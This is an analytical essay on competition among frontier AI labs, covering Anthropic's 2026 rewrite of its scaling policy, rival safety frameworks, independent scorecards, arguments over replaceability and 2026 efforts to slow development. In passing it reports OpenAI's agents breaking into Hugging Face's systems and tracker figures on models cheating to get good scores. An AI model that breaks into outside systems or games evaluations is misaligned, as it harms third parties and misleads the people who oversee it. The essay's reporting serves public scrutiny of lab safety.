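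Anthropic has a somewhat stronger claim to have spread the practice of training models on written principles. In December 2022 it described Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and its judgments guide further training. Two years later, OpenAI said it had taught its reasoning models the text of its safety rules and trained them to consult those rules before answering. However, DeepMind had trained a chatbot on 23 written rules three months before Anthropic's paper, with people judging whether it broke them. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to adopt something similar regardless of what Anthropic did, because using a model as the judge is cheaper than paying people to rate answers.

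### Exceptions for careless rivals

Companies can also copy each other's exceptions to safety rules. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of the RSP, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little to the total risk. In February 2025, DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April, according to The Decoder, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk did not increase.

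Anthropic was the first of the three to publish such an exception, and the others followed within six months. This timing is as strong evidence of a race to the bottom as the timing of the 2023 policies is of a race to the top. Both cases have the same weakness, because each company might have made the same changes regardless of its rivals. No developer is known to have formally used one of these exceptions.

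OpenAI's revision was only partly a retreat. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened its requirements for reducing severe risks. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that the new version was clearly better than the old one and praised it for covering the danger that a misaligned model might cause harm inside the company. But the reviewer thought it wasn't "much of a commitment" because it said too little about how reliable the safeguards had to be. Goldman and Kahn (2025) also reported, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the new framework no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk.

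Anthropic had weakened parts of its policy without mentioning rivals. In May 2025, eight days before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard for that level. Anthropic said the dangers at that level did not justify the protection because few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but a company that changes a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion. Since Anthropic did not cite competition, the change is poor evidence that rivals led it to lower its standards.

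### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic wrote that the original RSP's system of safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted by PC Gamer) if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The original policy made no exception for cases where a rival was close behind.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that general promise. In an appendix, the company now makes its promises to delay depend on its competitors. These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

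| Competitors' position | What Anthropic promises | Delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all who have such a model, or soon will, can contain the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards | Yes, until it does |
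| One has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| At least one is close behind and has weak safeguards | No specific promise | No promise |

The last row, in which a careless rival is about to catch up, is not in the appendix. The promises don't cover this case, although it is the one the founders of these labs feared most.

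Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so it is less likely to apply as more labs reach the frontier. If Anthropic had a 70 per cent chance of finding strong evidence that any one competitor has good safeguards, independently of the others, the chance that all of them qualify would be 49 per cent with two competitors and 24 per cent with four. Founding another lab could therefore weaken the promise even if the new lab did not cause any other lab to move faster.

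Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

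Anthropic also argued that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Most quick tests of biological knowledge could no longer rule out danger, but passing them did not prove that a model was dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the results came in. Anthropic had expected clear evidence at the thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence was ambiguous and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness. One company might also be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

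Not all of these reasons depend on rivals. If no company can build a safeguard, a promise to stop until it exists could mean stopping for good, even for a company with no competitors. But uncertain tests are a reason for better tests or a larger margin of safety, and Anthropic had applied ASL-3 as a precaution when it was unsure.

Critics saw the rewrite as proof that voluntary promises fail under pressure. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on its panel, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates Anthropic's policy, because declining to promise a delay is different from planning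 an unsafe release.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies had created the race by stalling regulation for years. He thought Anthropic was the most striking example because it had talked so much about safety. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, had warned in 2024 that such commitments could "fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He was right about the result, though Anthropic blamed competition rather than profit. The two are hard to separate for a company that needs revenue to stay at the frontier.

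A conditional promise can still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain restraint if each responds to what the other does. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could reassure them that it won't undercut them. But the firms have to be able to tell whether the condition holds, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to do so. A conditional promise also gives a careless company no reason to improve, since Anthropic does not promise to wait for it.

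By the standard used earlier for faster development, there is strong evidence that rivals lowered Anthropic's standards, because Anthropic named them as a reason in a published document. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind has made a comparable statement crediting Anthropic's example for its first framework. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a company has much more reason to blame rivals when it lowers its standards than to credit rivals when it raises them. Anthropic might also have wanted more freedom for commercial reasons and cited competition because it was the most acceptable explanation.

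### After the rewrite

Anthropic replaced some of what it had removed with requirements to publish more. It must now report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It must also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways past its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished this in October 2026, nearly three months early. Because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, this is better evidence that it did the work than that it was held to a standard.

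In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticized Anthropic for the rewrite, among other things. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he also criticized it for being the first company to write a separate, weaker framework for complying with the law, with nothing binding on models used inside the company. OpenAI later published its own separate framework, but both companies were responding to the same laws. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and using very strict filters on biology.

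Anthropic then delayed its next model, although it had not promised to do so. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 the company postponed the start of training by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic had close competitors, so the February conditions probably did not require the delay. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a *Financial Times* report, adds that Anthropic activated part of the RSP that month. The critics were right about what Anthropic had stopped promising, but any who expected it never to delay a model were too pessimistic.

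OpenAI also became stricter in 2026, and it attributed this mainly to its own experience. In July its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links its new safeguards to that incident and to signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the extra monitoring increased the compute OpenAI needed by about 20 per cent. The accident and a threshold in OpenAI's own framework are enough to explain these safeguards without Anthropic's example. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators better fits the idea of a race to the top.

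### Independent scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most useful scorecard here because it has covered most of these companies several times. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66, where 3.0 is a B and 2.0 a C. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, well ahead of Meta at 1.32. xAI, another lab founded out of distrust, failed with 0.65. This edition did not grade SSI.

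Anthropic leads in some areas but not others. It received a B- for its safety framework, against a C+ for OpenAI and a C for DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ for their plans to control AI that could threaten humanity. OpenAI led in risk assessment, mainly because it ran a wider range of tests and involved more outside testers. A reviewer criticised Anthropic for having no independent audit.

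The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed, and its indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. But the institute is not an ally of Anthropic, which it condemned in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can improve itself.

Anthropic has less of a lead on scorecards that measure other things. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covers an academic index of how much companies disclose about their models. In 2025, Anthropic finished in the middle, alongside OpenAI, Google and Meta, while IBM scored 95 out of 100. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, though the researchers had changed some criteria and added companies.

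iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security start-up that tests how models behave. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score in 0.8 per cent of cases, and two of Anthropic's newest models did so in 4.1 per cent. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text the model reads, with Anthropic close behind. Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a possible conflict of interest given that OpenAI's model came first on cheating.

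Earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment give some idea of whether other companies have moved closer to Anthropic's standards. *Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that Anthropic got a C in the first edition and no other company scored above a D+.

| Company | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Summer 2026 |
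|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |

OpenAI's and DeepMind's scores have moved closer to Anthropic's since 2024, though changes in the indicators and the panel may explain some of that. The last two editions are easier to compare because they share 35 indicators, and neither company gained further on Anthropic between those editions. OpenAI's drop to a C means little because its score of 2.28 is just short of a C+. Meta's rise is more interesting because the company was never close to Anthropic's founders in outlook, but Meta was also publishing a fuller framework as American and European legal deadlines approached.

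If Anthropic's example raised standards, it did so mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, where people already had many of the same worries as Anthropic's founders and some of the same advisers. xAI and DeepSeek could see the same example, but their grades were worse in 2026 than in 2025. The companies with the most room to improve were the least likely to follow Anthropic, which matters a good deal because a lab that cuts corners can add to the danger however careful the others are.

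## The argument over whether someone else would have done it anyway

A lab does little harm by joining a race that others would have run just as fast without it. Anthropic's defenders rely heavily on this argument. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. Critics dispute that it is coming regardless, and they point out that the founders of one lab after another have made the same assumption.

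### What the defenders argue

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, because building it takes little more than data and computation. If one company does not build it, he wrote, others will do so "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw room only for a slight slowdown, in which democracies deny their rivals chips for a few years and use the lead to proceed more carefully.

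Amodei makes two separate claims, one about a single company and one about all companies in democracies, and the first could be true even if the second is false. By saying "nearly", he also concedes that a company's withdrawal would cause some delay, though he does not estimate how much.

Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic, defends the first claim in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast recorded in July 2025. He rejects the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would rather slow down, because he thinks many competitors do not believe in the risks and some may not mind them. He thinks these competitors would be delighted if Anthropic left, and would find it easier to recruit people who want to work at the frontier. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if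 everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome the delay, but thinks the world would be worse off overall without those people in the industry.

Karnofsky thinks a competitive frontier lab is much better placed than an outside group to do good in three ways. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can attract recruits by behaving responsibly, so that rivals have to behave better to compete for them. And it can tell the world what the most powerful models do, both in tests and in ordinary use. He admits that he is not a neutral party, that he once doubted whether a lab could compete and still put safety first, and that Anthropic's success at doing both may not last.

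Governments may also be more willing to listen to a frontier lab. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported, and proposes that the US government be able to block models that fail third-party safety tests. Anthropic's record is less consistent than that list suggests. In 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly criticised New York's RAISE Act, warning that large fines for minor violations could hurt smaller companies. The bill's author replied that it applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs. Anthropic's size gives it influence over such laws, but also a commercial interest in what they require.

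The last advantage is being ahead when models become dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. If he is right, a good deal depends on which company first has a model dangerous enough to need holding back.

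Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote a candid defence of this argument in November 2025, just before he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future, and that Anthropic might be the company that causes this. He does not think the benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk, and he sees only one viable justification for trying to build it, which is that somebody else might do so anyway. He feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than one with it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race even if its rivals do not, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

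If Carlsmith is right that the only viable justification is that somebody else would have done it anyway, a founder who is wrong about that has no defence.

### True of each lab and false of all of them

In an invented example, four developers are on course to reach a dangerous capability in 60, 62, 65 and 96 months. The people running the first three all say that others would get there anyway, and each is right about their own lab. If the leader alone withdraws, the capability arrives two months later, and if only the second or third withdraws, it isn't delayed at all. But if all three withdraw, it arrives 36 months later.

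The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would kill him. Neither shooter makes him worse off, since he would have died from the other bullet. Parfit concluded that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does none by itself.

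Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had considered this kind of reasoning and it did not apply to him. He said that asking what would happen "if everyone like me" withdrew makes sense only if other people's decisions match his, and most developers will race whatever he does. In terms of the example, he thinks the fourth developer would arrive at month 68, say, rather than month 96. Some critics think the gap is far larger. One of their guesses is that AGI would come five to ten years later if only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stopped, because most other developers follow those three. Neither side's figure is based on a calculation.

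Karnofsky's reply works better for one researcher choosing a job than for people whose decisions affect what many others do. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI together. Funders and career advisers give hundreds of people the same encouragement, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, has recommended jobs at Anthropic to engineers. Such an adviser should ask what would happen if everyone who followed their advice stayed away.

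The labs also appeared one after another, so an earlier founder could create the "someone else" whom a later founder feared. In Altman's 2015 email, it was Google. For Amodei's group in 2020, it was mainly OpenAI, which existed partly because Altman had made the same argument. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post, extends the pattern by proposing, as if nobody had tried it, that worried staff leave Anthropic and found a safer lab, with a nonprofit board in charge and a big technology company supplying the chips.

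Karnofsky partly accepts the historical version of the criticism. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that restraint might have spread around 2019 to 2021, when people worried about AI led all the main labs. Karnofsky agreed that a withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed AI more than one in 2025, though still only moderately. But he thought the earlier delay would have been worth less, because hardly anyone would have used the extra time well. This argument defends OpenAI's founders better than any they made themselves. It doesn't justify speeding AI up now, because Karnofsky says there is now plenty of useful safety work to do.

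### Who made AI inevitable

Dave Karpf (2026), who teaches political communication at George Washington University, rejects the premise that someone else would have done it anyway. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because a new technology develops where the money is, and regulation can change where that is. He also notes that the man describing the race was then winning it.

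Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* has the best evidence for this view. She reports that after GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computers and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not act on this until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources and had to scrape together their own. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an expensive technology without saying exactly what it would be good for. In her account, it took OpenAI's billionaire backers, its beliefs about AGI and Altman's talent for raising money to make anyone spend on that scale.

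Hao shows that other companies were slow, but not that they would never have done it. Chips improved every year, so a cheaper version of GPT-3 would eventually have tempted somebody. Still, Amodei claimed that others would build AI "nearly as fast", and the hesitation at Google and Meta counts against that, at least for the years before ChatGPT.

Predicting that AGI is coming whatever anyone does can help bring it about. Founders make this prediction to investors and recruits, the investors pay for a larger model, and the next group of founders can point to that model as proof that AGI is coming. Everyone involved can be sincere, but founders who are certain that AGI is coming anyway never have to ask whether they are helping to cause it.

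In January 2026, Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. The two essays are partly consistent, since he had allowed for a slight slowdown in January and still expected in September that agreement with authoritarian governments would be much harder than agreement among companies in democracies. But whether a substantial slowdown was tenable seems to have depended partly on what a few chief executives, including Amodei, were willing to propose.

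Rivals' responses to Amodei's call for a slowdown are a first test of Karnofsky's view that they do not want to slow down. Karnofsky had said he would have "egg on my face" if they secretly did, and that he could not believe it of Musk. Fourteen months later, Musk and Altman both endorsed Amodei's call, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed. Endorsing an essay does not commit either man to slowing down, so Karnofsky may still be right.

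### Whether a careful builder helps at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have both led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it hardly matters who builds superintelligence. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers train models they do not understand, so whoever builds superintelligence with anything like present methods would lose control of it, however good their intentions. On that view, a careful lab does no good by winning the race and only uses up time that governments need to agree on a ban.

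Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, made a milder version of the argument in a 2023 essay for *Time*. She compared AI developers to people standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them reasons that his neighbour might sprint for the riches, and that he can sprint more carefully. But if the ice breaks under either of them, both drown, so each may be better off walking. The comparison fits best if the danger is about the same whichever developer races. Amodei thinks the danger depends on who is racing, and most of his disagreement with these critics is about that.

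Other critics object on moral grounds. They say that if several people plan to murder Bob, you may not join in just because your attempt is slightly less likely to succeed. Defenders reply that Bob may die even if you refuse, and that with everyone's life at stake, they care more about saving him than about avoiding guilt themselves. In 1973 Bernard Williams discussed a similar case, in which George, a chemist who hates chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them and knows that someone keener will take it if he refuses. Williams thought that simply concluding George should accept left out something about his integrity. Anthropic's founders have a weaker case for taking part than George in one respect, because he would have slowed the work by doing it without enthusiasm, whereas they were among the best in the world at theirs.

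Critics who complain about talent are also talking about that skill. Karnofsky concedes that some people work on capabilities because they care about safety. Many of them might otherwise have done independent research or campaigned for regulation. Carlsmith grants that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI, which could make them think alike and hesitate to criticise the company. He joined anyway because he thought he could do this particular work better there.

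The talented people who joined these labs may also have lent them credibility. Critics say that the phrase "responsible scaling" assumes that scaling can be responsible. They argue that people who feared AI would have readily opposed GPT-3 if Meta had built it, but many offered support or kept quiet because respected members of their own circle built it. Carlsmith accepts that his joining Anthropic may lead others to trust it too much, and says he published his reservations partly for that reason. This added credibility would have done serious harm if determined opposition could have stopped OpenAI in 2019, but the movement was small then, and it is hard to see how it could have done so.

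Some critics also reject the claim that one lab's withdrawal changes little. No company of Anthropic's size has ever closed because it feared what its product might do, and they think the shock of its closure would frighten politicians and other labs' staff more than any essay. However, worried researchers have been resigning in public for years, and the April Fools' post jokes that governments would surely act if that ever happened. Closing a company worth more than a trillion dollars would be a much stronger signal, but nobody knows how long its effect would last.

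### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how these disagreements fit together. Two labs are racing. The careless one has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins there is a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Its more careful rival has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if it wins. The overall risk is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20, or 32 per cent.

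A third lab now joins. It carries a risk of only 10 per cent and has a 25 per cent chance of winning, which leaves 30 per cent for the careless lab and 45 per cent for the other. But it also brings the technology forward by m months, and each month of lost safety research raises every lab's risk by a hundredth of its size. Finally, the two older labs respond to the newcomer, and their risk changes by a proportion x, upwards if they cut corners and downwards if they copy its safeguards. The overall risk, in per cent, becomes

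(1 + 0.01m) × [(1 + x) × (0.3 × 50 + 0.45 × 20) + 0.25 × 10]

With m = 6 and x = 0, this comes to 28.1 per cent, so the new lab has made the world about four percentage points safer. Each row of the table changes one assumption, except the fifth, which changes two.

| Assumption | Risk without the new lab | Risk with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months sooner, rivals behave as before | 32.0% | 28.1% | −3.9 |
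| Rivals copy its safeguards (x = −0.1) | 32.0% | 25.5% | −6.5 |
| Rivals cut corners (x = 0.2) | 32.0% | 33.2% | +1.2 |
| Two years sooner instead of six months | 32.0% | 32.9% | +0.9 |
| It takes wins only from the careful rival, and is no safer | 32.0% | 33.9% | +1.9 |
| A newcomer with a 35% risk would otherwise have taken its place | 34.7% | 28.1% | −6.6 |

The rivals' response is the factor that most easily turns the new lab's effect from net good to net harm. The new lab does net harm once x is above about 0.15, which raises the careless lab's risk from 50 to about 58 per cent and the other's from 20 to about 23. If the rivals do not react, it does net harm only if it brings the technology forward by more than about 21 months. The two sides also disagree about whether a new lab makes its rivals more or less risky, whereas everyone can agree that lost months are bad and that fewer wins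 for the careless lab are good. Rivals have reacted in both ways, hurrying some releases and also adopting safety policies like Anthropic's.

The last row shows the replaceability argument. If a worse lab would otherwise have been founded and sped up the race just as much, the careful lab is not to blame for the lost six months, and it gets credit for the whole difference in risk between itself and the lab it displaced. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead change the risk assigned to each lab. If that risk is 95 per cent for every lab, it makes no difference which one wins, and only the lost months matter.

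### Replaceability in 2015, 2021 and 2024

OpenAI was probably the hardest of the three to replace. In 2015 few organisations were trying to build AGI, and fewer still would pay for it. Google was one of them, so Altman was right that somebody else was trying, but Google's hesitation over large models suggests that it would have taken longer without a competitor. Some critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. A year or two seems easier to defend, given what Google already had running internally in 2021. If Karnofsky is right that people would have done little with the extra time, losing a month then did less harm than losing a month would now.

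OpenAI may have done more damage by weakening cooperation on AI. Yudkowsky later wrote on Twitter that its launch had wrecked an early spirit of cooperation by shifting attention to who would get the technology. He may exaggerate how much cooperation there was. But DeepMind's leaders had taken the danger seriously before OpenAI existed, so it was far from clear in 2015 that the new lab would be more careful.

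By 2021 it had become much more plausible that someone else would have done it anyway, because several rich companies could copy GPT-3. OpenAI and Google would have built larger models with or without Anthropic. But nobody else was likely to create a frontier lab whose leaders put catastrophic risk first.

Anthropic's defenders therefore assume that others would have caused the same harms without it, but would not have produced the same benefits. Both can be true, since more people may be able to build large models than are willing to hold one back. But the benefits have to be tested in the same way as the harms, and some of them, such as training models on written principles, would probably have arrived anyway. The excuse for the harms has also grown weaker as Anthropic has succeeded. When it had 50 people and an unreleased chatbot, it could say that it made little difference to the pace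 of the race, but that is harder to say of a company that Karpf described as winning.

Safe Superintelligence was easy to replace as a competitor in 2024, when several large companies were already racing and investors were funding dozens of new labs. But the replaceability argument fits Sutskever's plan poorly. If SSI's research idea is as good as he hopes, nobody else would have built the same thing at the same time, and SSI could make superintelligence arrive much sooner. He would then have to defend SSI by arguing that its version is safer than the ones it overtakes, and so far he has shown outsiders no evidence of that.

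## Whether distrust between the labs prevents them from slowing down together

If the leading labs slowed down together, none could use a rival's continued work as a reason to keep going. But each would have to trust the others to keep their promises, which may be hard for companies whose founders started them because they distrusted a rival's leaders. Amodei has said he left OpenAI because he could not trust someone there, and any agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would need both his and Altman's consent.

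### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, three years before Anthropic was founded, OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. OpenAI wrote that it feared late AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

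OpenAI was still using this promise, often called the assist clause, to make its case to the public in February 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents it, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that OpenAI never defined which projects would qualify or how close to AGI they would have to be. The clause also works best when one lab is clearly ahead. If Anthropic had a 55 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI, at most a few months behind, would probably have nearly the same chance and could reasonably deny that Anthropic would get there first. OpenAI's leaders would also have to judge whether a competitor shared their values. To apply the clause to Anthropic,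 Altman would have to concede the race to people who left his company because they distrusted its leadership.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise in OpenAI's Charter to step aside. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be right in practice, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise.

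Altman's reasons for spreading AI widely are also hard to reconcile with the clause. Desmarais quotes a post on Altman's blog in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the only solution was for no one to have the ring. If OpenAI put its staff and chips behind whichever lab was ahead, that lab would have something close to the ring. OpenAI's founders feared this kind of concentration at Google in 2015. Someone with that fear has a reason to keep competing with the leader even if the leader is careful.

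### The merger approach of November 2023

OpenAI's directors came closest to ending the competition with Anthropic in the days after they dismissed Altman. Reuters, citing *The Information*, reported at the time that they had asked Amodei to replace Altman and had suggested merging the two companies, and that he had declined both. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever recalled a proposal for Anthropic's leaders to run the merged company and a call between them and the board, though he did not know which side had made the first contact. He said Anthropic was excited at first but then raised practical obstacles, and the talks went no further. He had strongly opposed the merger, while the other directors were more open to it.

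The two sides were talking within days of Altman's removal, which gives some support to the idea that distrust of him had kept the companies apart. But Sutskever distrusted Altman too, and still did not want to join Anthropic. A merger also faced other difficulties. Most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft, Anthropic had recently taken money from Google and Amazon, and US law forbids mergers that substantially reduce competition. Even a completed merger might not have slowed the pace, because the combined management could have used both companies' leading researchers and chips to go faster.

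### From the July letter to the White House Accord

The next serious attempts came in 2026 and aimed only to slow the competition. In July, employees of frontier labs published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said his views had changed because AI was increasingly being used to build the next generation of AI, which he called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

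Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, as banks sometimes do with supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which Amodei considered the key to verifying any later promise.

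Altman replied that he agreed and that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to adopt the same kind of evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

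On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the Accord is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast they may develop AI. Safe Superintelligence did not sign it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also held back work separately. OpenAI began its pause in September and had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol by 19 November. Anthropic postponed training its next model that same month. The companies seem to have taken turns, so a customer or investor who disliked waiting for one could go to the other.

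### What the promises had produced by December

The promise about evaluators had produced the most results. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's evaluators were at work by the end of November. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI said it was fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating to the Accord's weaker commitment, though he hoped the first phase would lead to more.

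Anthropic's own restrictions went further than its September commitment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the general release of new frontier models until it got better at spotting misuse. It also barred newly trained models that advance the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except in safety work. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic adopted all these measures on its own and can end them when it likes.

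The industry showed no sign yet of slowing. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 5 November METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data, which found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was still doing that review when Amodei called for a slowdown, so it is a poor test of whether he meant it, but it does show how much speed the labs would have to give up.

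### The search for a common limit

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal for a joint limit. He based it on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. It is the average of

−ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent. A more recent model scored 0.76, or about 47 per cent. OpenAI says a model at that level began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years.

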